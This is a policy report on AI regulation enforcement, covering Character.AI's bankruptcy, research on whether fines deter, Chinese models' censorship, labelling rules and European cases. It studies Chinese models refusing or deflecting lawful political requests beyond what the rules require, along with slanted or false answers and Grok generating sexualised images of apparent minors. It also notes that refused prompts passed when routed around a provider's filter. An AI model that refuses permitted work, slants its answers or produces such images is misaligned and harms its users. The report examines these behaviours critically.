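The figures in Adams's declaration to the court, which Bot Mutiny takes from 404 Media's reporting, better support the company's first explanation. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. Character.AI was therefore at least $4.7 million short each month before paying employees or lawyers.

The company cut costs but kept losing money. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month. Those two costs alone exceeded its peak monthly revenue by $4.2 million. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Legal bills can therefore explain at most about half of the loss, and probably much less, since revenue had likely fallen and the company had other expenses. Koebler reports that the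 bankruptcy filings describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

The law could also have hurt Character.AI beyond its legal bills. Barring teenagers from chats presumably lost it users, and investors may have hesitated to fund a company that other families and states could sue. Adams wrote that many employees left because they doubted the company would last. But rivals with bigger legal problems, such as OpenAI, have kept raising money, so lawsuits alone don't usually drive investors away.

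To save money, Character.AI had also stopped building its own foundation models and started adapting open-weight ones. By the time it went bankrupt, it was more of a deployer than a developer.

### The sale of users' chats

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 Democratic and Republican attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address safety and privacy. They worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors.

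Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on November 13, and the next day Character.AI chose its $10 million offer for the app as the opening bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company tried to keep the name of the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid on condition that Character.AI disclose the backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

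On November 24, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale of Character.AI's assets. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says the sale would transfer private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the data also includes the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorneys general point out that Character.AI's privacy policy promised not to sell personal information.

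A company's promise in its privacy policy not to transfer personal data has legal force in bankruptcy. The Bankruptcy Code generally allows a sale that breaks the promise only after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise the court and the judge has approved the terms.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is a little over a dollar for each US account, and the sale included the brand and the AI models. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

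In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling data to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will keep the service running, so adults' accounts and chats will transfer, but accounts of users under 18 will not. The attorneys general may have won this exclusion, although the company doesn't credit them. The exclusion may miss many children, because those who registered with a false age look like adults in the company's records. In early December, the court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was due on December 7 and 8.

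### Why a bankrupt company may be beyond further penalty

When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay freezes most private lawsuits against it, but a state can usually continue a consumer protection case, win an order to change the product and have a court set the penalty. To collect the money, though, the state has to claim its share alongside the other creditors.

Suppose the company has $45 million left after the costs of the bankruptcy and owes $50 million in ordinary debts and a $100 million penalty. If it is liquidated under Chapter 7, penalties that don't compensate anyone for a loss rank behind ordinary debts, so the state receives nothing. If the penalty instead ranks equally with other debts, each creditor gets 30 cents on the dollar. The state receives $30 million, and the ordinary creditors, who could include suppliers and families with unpaid settlements, receive $15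 million instead of $45 million. The shareholders, who would have earned the profits from breaking the law, lose nothing more because their shares are already worthless.

The buyer may also escape penalties for the old company's violations. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the formal notice of the sale, describes a proposed sale of the assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law permits. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that a similar sale protected TWA's buyer from discrimination claims against the airline. Without this protection, bidders would pay less, and creditors would recover less. States can still sue the buyer for its own violations.

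This limits how much a fine can deter. A $5 billion penalty deters a company with $50 million in assets about as much as a $50 million penalty does. But penalties can still reach its managers after the company fails. Kentucky's complaint names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants along with the company, and the automatic stay in bankruptcy normally protects only the company.

### Do privacy fines deter?

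No study has measured whether fines deter AI developers, and there have been too few fines for such a study. The closest evidence comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of annual global revenue, or about fifteen days' worth.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology services, such as advertising and analytics tools, used by more than 27,000 popular websites. Each service can send visitors' data to another company, so using fewer reduces a website's legal risk. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer services for European visitors. The overall reduction had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted for advertising, the category regulators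 scrutinised most.

Regulators had imposed very few large fines by then. Websites seem to have changed their behaviour because they expected punishment, then relaxed when it did not come. Other explanations are possible. For example, some sites may have dropped useful tools in a panic and restored them once they worked out how to comply. The maximum fine did not change during those months, so its size can't explain the rebound in tool use.

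Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, compared companies' share returns around the time of their fines with the returns predicted from the wider market. On average, shares lost about 1% over up to three days, or $1 billion for a company worth $100 billion, and the lost value was usually much greater than the fine. But a short fall in the share price reflects investors' views and doesn't show whether managers became more careful. Investors sometimes even welcome a fine, as when Facebook's shares rose after news of its $5 billion settlement with the FTC broke in July 2019, probably because investors had feared something worse.

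Research on other corporate wrongdoing suggests that damage to reputation can cost companies far more than legal penalties, but not for every kind of offence. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misleading financial statements. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million, and the estimated damage to reputation was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, with no comparable loss from damage to reputation.

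The usual explanation is that people punish a company that has cheated them but mostly keep buying from one that has harmed somebody else. If that holds for AI, a developer that leaks its customers' chats stands to lose more business than one that pirates books. Copyright law would then need larger penalties than privacy law to deter equally well.

Environmental enforcement also offers the best evidence that fines can work. Shimshack and Ward studied American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two thirds. Most of the improvement came from other mills, whose managers had apparently concluded that the regulator was serious. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

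That last result counts against the view that Chinese regulators achieve much through talks and warnings. But a warning may have more effect in China, because the official who gives it might later refuse to let the company launch a product, a risk that paper mill managers didn't face.

Small fines can even backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a fine of about $3, late pickups there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting now seemed to feel that they had paid for the extra time. Companies are very different from parents, but a fine worth five minutes of revenue could similarly lead managers to see it as a payment for breaking the rule.

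### Licences, jobs and prison

A suspension costs a large developer far more than the fixed fines. A company with $8 billion in annual revenue loses $22 million if a regulator takes its service offline for a day, about fifteen times the top fine under the Cybersecurity Law. Managers also know they can't use shareholders' money to pay off a suspension and carry on as before.

Regulators find it harder to carry out a threatened shutdown than to impose a fine, because a shutdown also hurts the company's users, its business customers and perhaps the national AI industry. The CAC kept Didi out of app stores for eighteen months, but passengers who already had the app could still use it, and rival services were available. It has taken small AI services offline for skipping the security assessment but let ByteDance keep its products running after labelling failures. If managers at the largest companies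 think a shutdown is almost impossible, the threat may deter them less than a moderate fine that they expect to pay.

Personal penalties avoid part of this problem, because a regulator can punish a manager without shutting down the product. In a 2007 Deloitte survey for Britain's competition regulator, companies ranked criminal penalties as the strongest deterrent to breaking competition law, followed by disqualification of directors. Fines came fourth, behind bad publicity. However, the companies were describing their own motives and might have had reasons to play down fines.

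China has sentenced the operators of small AI services such as Alien Chat to prison, but executives at large companies have so far faced penalties more like the personal fines on Didi's leaders. In the United States, Florida and Texas have named Sam Altman as a defendant in their suits against OpenAI. Those are civil cases, so if Altman loses, he could have to pay money or obey a court order but could not be sentenced to prison.

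## Whether companies change their products to comply

Only product changes caused by a law are evidence that the law binds companies. Companies also drop features that lose money and add safeguards after bad publicity.

The best way to test whether a rule changes products is to compare those it covers with similar ones it doesn't. Suppose a Chinese company labels 30% of AI videos in its domestic app and 20% in its overseas app. China then introduces a labelling law, and the figures rise to 90% and 35%. The overseas app rose by 15 points without the law, so the domestic app would probably have risen by about as much anyway. The law would then account for the other 45 points of the domestic app's 60-point rise. This calculation assumes that the two apps would otherwise have changed by similar amounts. None of the cases below has figures this good, but several allow part of the comparison.

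### How Chinese models answer political questions

Researchers have measured political refusals better than any other kind of compliance. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that had been censored on social media. They generally asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations.

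When asked questions in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. But the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the foreign models' range, so their errors may be ordinary mistakes.

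Training on censored text seems to explain at most part of the gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models. If it explained the whole gap, switching to English should remove most of it, but the switch reduced refusals by much less than that. The gap also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply less capable or more prone to refuse on every topic.

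Pan and Xu had only one before-and-after comparison. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before China's generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than later Chinese models. But this is a single model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. They say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. An official notice they quote about a 2025 campaign in Beijing provides a more direct link, crediting companies such as 360 with blocking politically sensitive content more accurately.

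Most of those models are now old. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including recent ones from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China.

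| Setting of the request | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| A fictional place | 29% | 0.3% |

The American models also refused more when the request concerned China, even though no Chinese regulator supervises them at home, so law may not explain all of the Chinese models' gap. That gap was 62 points, compared with 23 for the American models, which leaves about 39 points particular to the Chinese developers. Chinese law is the obvious explanation for much of that difference, though training data could account for some of it.

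Other research finds this kind of caution outside China. A study by Meta's Oversight Board, described in HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), found that ten leading models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones. Fortune (2026) reports evidence that the training data of American models also includes Chinese state media content, but no sign that Beijing deliberately manipulated their developers.

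The Chinese models refused more than a narrow reading of the rules would require. They declined 42% of requests that criticised a government without calling for people to organise, and 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government. These averages include requests about foreign and fictional places. Three of the four models correctly distinguished criticism from mobilisation about 95% of the time when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, so an inability to tell the two apart doesn't explain the refusals. One possible reason is that a developer risks more trouble for a forbidden answer than for an unnecessary refusal. The filing standard limits unnecessary refusals, but developers write the questions used to test for them.

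### Why counting refusals is not enough

In Chinese, the models often deflected requests without openly refusing them, for instance by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An English-language audit that counts only refusals would miss most of this avoidance.

Some newer models hardly ever refuse to answer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of nine open-weight models, found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 refused none of its questions about topics sensitive to the Communist Party, but its answers received the study's highest score for slant. The study therefore interprets the fall in refusals as a shift from refusing questions to giving slanted answers. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured slant by counting how many Party talking points a model's answers agreed with. Answers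 from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but only 7% in English.

Most users of Chinese models will rarely notice content restrictions. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which covered a wide range of subjects, DeepSeek refused under 3% of prompts in both languages tested, and its refusals clustered on sensitive Chinese topics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight Chinese models on financial questions and recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts. Fifteen came from three DeepSeek models that each refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

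Complying with political content rules costs a developer little, because the developer has to worsen only a small number of answers, most of which no business customer would pay for.

### In the model or in the service

A company can train a restriction into a model's weights, or it can put a filter in front of the model on its own servers. A filter is better evidence that the company decided to comply, because the company has to install it, while a restriction in the weights might have come unintentionally from the training data.

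Chinese developers both build restrictions into their models and add separate filters. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 kept its political restrictions when people ran it on their own computers. Moonshot relies heavily on filters. Its programming interface blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer them, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026). In the financial test, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own interface but answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through an intermediary. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes Qwen3 Max's error messages on questions about Taiwan to a similar filter.

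Moonshot's pattern fits a law that regulates services more clearly than published weights. DeepSeek's is harder to explain that way. Training one model for everyone may be cheaper, and the filing standard calls for testing answers before any outside filter changes them.

Restrictions in a model's weights can reach users whom Chinese law doesn't cover, but further training can remove them. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Developers used its answers to build a second model, which answered that there was evidence.

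### The withdrawal of custom chatbots

The rules on human-like chatbots, which took effect on July 15, 2026, produced the most visible change to Chinese products. Tencent removed the companion feature from Yuanbao on June 30. On July 3, ByteDance told Doubao users that custom agents would go offline on July 15, and Alibaba's Qwen sent a similar notice the next morning. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen planned to remove human-like and user-made agents on July 10 and its other agent functions on July 15. Doubao's notice did not mention the law and attributed the change to "product function adjustments".

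Three rivals dropped much the same feature within about two weeks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They removed more than the law required, including study aids and work assistants, which the rules generally exempt.

In *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (2026), the Chinese business commentator Wang Zhiyuan argues that regulation triggered the shutdown of personalized AI agents, but that the business model was the main reason. Users had made millions of agents, and telling tutors from girlfriends would have cost more than the feature was worth. When Doubao had temporarily removed every agent except its main one, activity and retention barely changed. MiniMax earned about $5 per paying user from its companion apps, compared with $56 from Hailuo, another of its products. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), the analyst Liu Dingding also cites both compliance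 and weak commercial prospects.

What happened to the specialised companion apps supports this mixed explanation. ByteDance stayed in the business. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that the company's notice sent users to a separate companion app. That app was Maoxiang, which the CAC had named in April for labelling failures. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Doubao gave users three months to move their data to Maoxiang. It also reports that several other chatbots took in people leaving Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks.

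The timing of the changes seems to have depended on the rules, while whether a company left or adapted depended on the economics. A company with a profitable companion feature would probably have kept it and paid for the safeguards. The identity checks are better evidence that the law binds, because they cost money and drive some users away. A company that only wanted to cut an unprofitable feature would have had no reason to add them.

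### How much AI content carries a label

Companies also introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools when the labelling measures took effect in September 2025. They included DeepSeek, Zhipu, the video app Douyin and the social network Xiaohongshu, known abroad as Rednote (Caixin Global, 2025).

ByteDance comes closest to offering a comparison between a covered and an uncovered product. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) reports that its image and video service Jimeng puts visible watermarks on free users' output in China. Its overseas service Seedance 2.0, which does not have to follow the Chinese rules, leaves them off by default. The products are similar, and the main difference is the law. Customer demand can't explain the Chinese watermarks, since Jimeng sells their removal as a benefit for paying users.

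Selling content without a visible label can be legal. The measures let a provider supply it if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and if the provider keeps records for at least six months. The hidden label must stay in the file.

The labelling system works less well after a file leaves the provider. A screenshot or a change of format can remove the hidden label, and sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, will remove the visible one. Platforms then have to detect AI content themselves. Commercial detectors recognised 91% of fully synthetic images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered. Rednote receives more than 9 million posts a day, so even a good detector would miss a great deal of AI content.

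Platforms have also wrongly marked so much human work as possibly AI-generated that some artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they made it.

The evidence on how many labels survive is anecdotal. The review's author still found many obviously synthetic videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat in early June 2026, after repeated enforcement campaigns. China Daily's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) reports that in May the regulator ordered platforms to make uploaders choose a label before publishing a short video. That changes the product for everyone, but an uploader can still choose the wrong label.

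A better measurement exists for platforms that only promised to label AI-generated content. A reporter at Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These rates leave plenty of room for a legal duty to improve on voluntary promises. Testing whether the Chinese duty has done so would require the same experiment on Rednote and WeChat, with a few hundred test posts.

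### Privacy is harder to check

Anyone can ask a chatbot about the Tiananmen Square crackdown and read its response, but outsiders can't see whether a company removed a user's conversation from its training data. They can see an app's requests for contacts or location and read its privacy policy, but neither shows what the company does with data on its own servers.

The closest thing to an audit of Chinese developers is the police ministry centre's list of May 2025, which included Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot runs a strict political filter but has failed a government test of its data collection. The two findings are more than a year apart, and the company may have corrected the app since, so they are only weak evidence of uneven compliance.

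Companies are likely to comply more fully with rules on political content than with rules on user data. A political filter affects few answers, but a developer that gives up users' conversations loses data that helps it improve its product. Regulators can also test political answers by asking a chatbot a list of questions. To enforce the July chatbot rules' restrictions on training on sensitive conversations, an inspector would have to trace data through the company's systems.

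American developers have little federal privacy law to comply with, and their privacy policies reflect this. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford compared six developers' policies and found that all six appeared to use people's chats for training by default. Anthropic had adopted this default only that August, allowing consumers to opt out. Comparing policies can't show whether companies broke them, but it does show that market pressure alone had not made privacy the default.

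### What California made developers publish

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve subjects, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

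OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documents to comply. Of the changes companies made in the United States, these are the easiest to attribute to a law, since the companies had no other reason to publish them in that form. The documents contain little new information. They describe broad categories such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic data, so a novelist who reads them still can't tell whether a developer used her books. Because the law requires a "high-level summary", it is hard to say that such a document violates it.

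Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in December 2025, arguing that it would take xAI's trade secrets without compensation and force the company to speak. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. He did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, provides a baseline from just before California's law took effect. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. If later scores rise for the items the law requires companies to disclose and stay flat for the rest, the law will be the likely cause.

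Senate Bill 53, in force since the same day, covers the largest developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published such frameworks voluntarily before the law existed, so the documents are poor evidence of its effect. But a developer that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law.

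The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that this rating required extra protection in case the model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the duty applied only when a model could also act independently over long periods, and said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

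The dispute was over ambiguous wording that OpenAI had written. A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises, but also to make the next ones vaguer. Comparing successive frameworks would show which effect is stronger.

### ChatGPT for teenagers

OpenAI changed ChatGPT for teenagers soon after the family of Adam Raine sued it over his suicide.

| Date | Legal or political event | What OpenAI did |
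|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | The Raine family sues | Publishes plans for better safeguards, including parental controls |
| September 2 | | Promises parental controls within a month |
| September 11 | FTC orders seven companies to answer questions about chatbots and children | |
| September 16 | Adam's father testifies in the Senate | Announces a system to estimate users' ages and stricter rules for teenagers |
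| September 29 | | Launches parental controls |
| October 13 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | |
| January 2026 | The California law takes effect | Starts to roll out age estimation |

The order of events rules out some causes. The FTC's questions can't have prompted a promise that OpenAI had made nine days earlier. The company also launched parental controls before California enacted its law, although managers could anticipate it. The lawsuit is a more likely cause, since the controls arrived 34 days after it. OpenAI had probably started work on them before the lawsuit and then sped up.

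Even so, the lawsuit also drew news coverage, and OpenAI could have acted because of the legal risk or because parents and advertisers were reading about Adam's death. Meta's case comes close to showing how a company responds to publicity without a lawsuit. On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training the chatbots to avoid romantic talk and discussion of self-harm with teenagers. But by then a senator had opened an inquiry and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies, so Meta had legal reasons to act as well.

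Character.AI, which barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, faced lawsuits, pressure from regulators and bad publicity at the same time. None of these American cases shows how much the law contributed by itself. Measuring that would require comparison with a company that had the same bad press but no realistic prospect of being sued, and such companies are rare in the United States.

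Nor does a new safety feature necessarily work, as the tests that Oregon cites in its suit against OpenAI suggest.

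## Whether foreign regulators do what home regulators do not

Italian or South Korean regulators have no reason to treat an American or Chinese developer as a national champion. If they punish conduct that the home regulator does not punish on similar evidence, the home regulator may be sparing the company. If they take just as long or lose in court, the home regulator's delay may have a more ordinary cause than favouritism. The comparison is rough because the laws differ. European privacy regulators can fine a company for a first offence under the GDPR, while the FTC usually can't.

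### Italy's case against OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. On April 11 the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make a list of changes. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of the month.

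*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) credits the ban with getting OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. The FTC's 2023 inquiry covered the same bug but has had no public outcome.

The Garante's attempt to punish OpenAI was less successful. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million ($15.6 million) and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, had told users too little, and had failed to report the bug or verify users' ages. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. The fine equaled about a day and a half of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2024.

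A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. The reasons became public in May. In the judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante had no authority to decide the case. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

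Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with one lead regulator for processing that affects several countries. If the company has no EU establishment, every national regulator can act against it. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. It created an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary on February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty proceedings.

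The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were over by then, and it had sent the continuing ones to Dublin. Colla rejected the distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion by the EU's board of privacy regulators, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. According to the opinion, the issue arises "mainly" with continuing violations, which Colla took to mean that it can also arise with finished ones. She added that a court should not have to analyse the violation before it knows which regulator was entitled to act.

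### Can anyone still punish the launch?

The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish DPC to take up the Italian allegations, writing in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that the file "merely changes hands".

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that the DPC can act on violations that ended before OpenAI's Irish subsidiary existed. The DPC's authority comes from OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, so the DPC had no connection to the company's conduct at launch. If the Garante has lost its authority and the DPC never had any, nobody can punish that conduct. The clearest example is the deadline for reporting the bug, which expired before OpenAI created the subsidiary.

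A developer could exploit this by launching from abroad and setting up an Irish office once national cases accumulate. But a single judge in a court of first instance issued the judgment, and in June an appeal to Italy's supreme court was still possible. Colla also listed urgent temporary measures among the exceptions to the one-stop shop. Regulators therefore keep the kind of power that made OpenAI change ChatGPT in 2023, even if they can't impose a fine afterwards.

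Other European regulators did not punish the launch either. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations into it in 2023, but none had published a final decision by March 2026. These regulators had no national champion like OpenAI to protect, so the FTC's silence over the same events is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks.

Sending cases to Dublin has its own problems, including slow collection of fines. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* quotes the privacy group noyb as saying that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has announced against large American companies. Much of the rest is under appeal, so the low figure doesn't prove that the DPC isn't trying to collect, but the delay still makes the fines cheaper for the companies.

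The DPC has been more effective when it has tried to change what companies do:

- In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and some removal of identifying details.
- In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month without a fine.

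No federal regulator forced similar concessions for American users. The two Irish cases are good evidence that privacy law can affect how AI models are trained, though American and Chinese regulators have rarely achieved this.

Italy has also fined smaller chatbot companies. In 2025 it fined Luka, the American maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that Italy fined Character.AI €158,000 over its handling of data. That was about a day's revenue for Character.AI at its peak, so it can't have contributed much to the bankruptcy. But the Italian regulator had completed a penalty against the company, which no American authority had done.

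### DeepSeek abroad

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On January 28 the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, where it stored that data and whether it trained its models on it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer "completely insufficient" and on January 30 ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores.

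DeepSeek's legal argument was weak. The GDPR applies to a foreign company that offers a service, even a free one, to people in the EU, whether or not it has an office there. But DeepSeek had no office or known assets in Italy that the Garante could use to collect a fine or enforce an order.

In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. That is true of the official app, but an order against DeepSeek doesn't stop other companies from running its published models on their own servers. An Italian business can therefore use the models without sending anything to China, which removes much of the privacy problem.

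South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek. Its Personal Information Protection Commission began asking questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads in mid-February, though people who already had the app could keep using it.

The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without asking users or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. It had sent Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, what users typed into the chatbot. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the user experience, and it stopped sending the text on April 10.

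The commission told DeepSeek to delete the text it had already transferred. During the inquiry, the company let users opt out of training, added an age check, and published a Korean privacy policy. It did not have to pay a fine, and downloads resumed on April 28, about ten weeks after they stopped.

Chinese regulators have announced no penalty against DeepSeek over these transfers, although China's own privacy law requires a company to tell people when it passes their data to another company. In 2026 the CAC cited DeepSeek as a good example in its AI campaign. The Korean findings therefore suggest that Chinese regulators either missed a privacy problem at a leading developer or chose not to publicise it.

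It isn't clear why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul but not in Rome. Korean regulators offered a quick way back into the market, while a dozen European authorities were soon investigating DeepSeek, and satisfying one would not have ended the other cases. Christakis and Monga point out that DeepSeek could change this by opening a recognised EU office. Every pending national case would then move to the country where it opened that office, under the Rome court's reasoning.

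DeepSeek did later deal with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which closed a case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its answers could be false. Adding a warning takes little effort, whereas the Garante had objected to how DeepSeek handles data.

### Fines that Clearview AI has not paid

Clearview AI, a New York company, built a facial recognition system from billions of photos it copied from websites and social media without the knowledge of the people in them. It sells the system mainly to police. European regulators found that it had no legal basis for processing those people's faces.

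| Country | Penalty | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for ignoring the order | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | 2022; still in dispute |

The four EU countries' penalties add up to €95.7 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of it. The company says that it has no customers or place of business in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". A regulator would need an American court's help to collect the money, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties.

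If Clearview thinks there is a 1% chance that it will ever have to pay, the expected cost of all four penalties is less than €1 million. Doubling them would add less than another million. The Dutch regulator has therefore looked into holding Clearview's directors personally liable, since they may want to travel to Europe.

American law has constrained Clearview more, although mainly through private lawsuits under an Illinois law on biometric data. In 2022 the company settled with the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed not to sell access to its database to most private businesses nationwide. Clearview was too short of cash for an ordinary settlement of a separate class action, so in 2025 a judge approved one that gave the plaintiffs a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. The fines abroad were nominally larger, but they did not give anyone a share of the company.

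### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photos, and the chatbot posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that in eleven days Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Regulators in many countries faced the same product at the same time, so their responses can be compared unusually directly.

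| Authority | First steps in 2026 | Result reported by early December |
|---|---|---|
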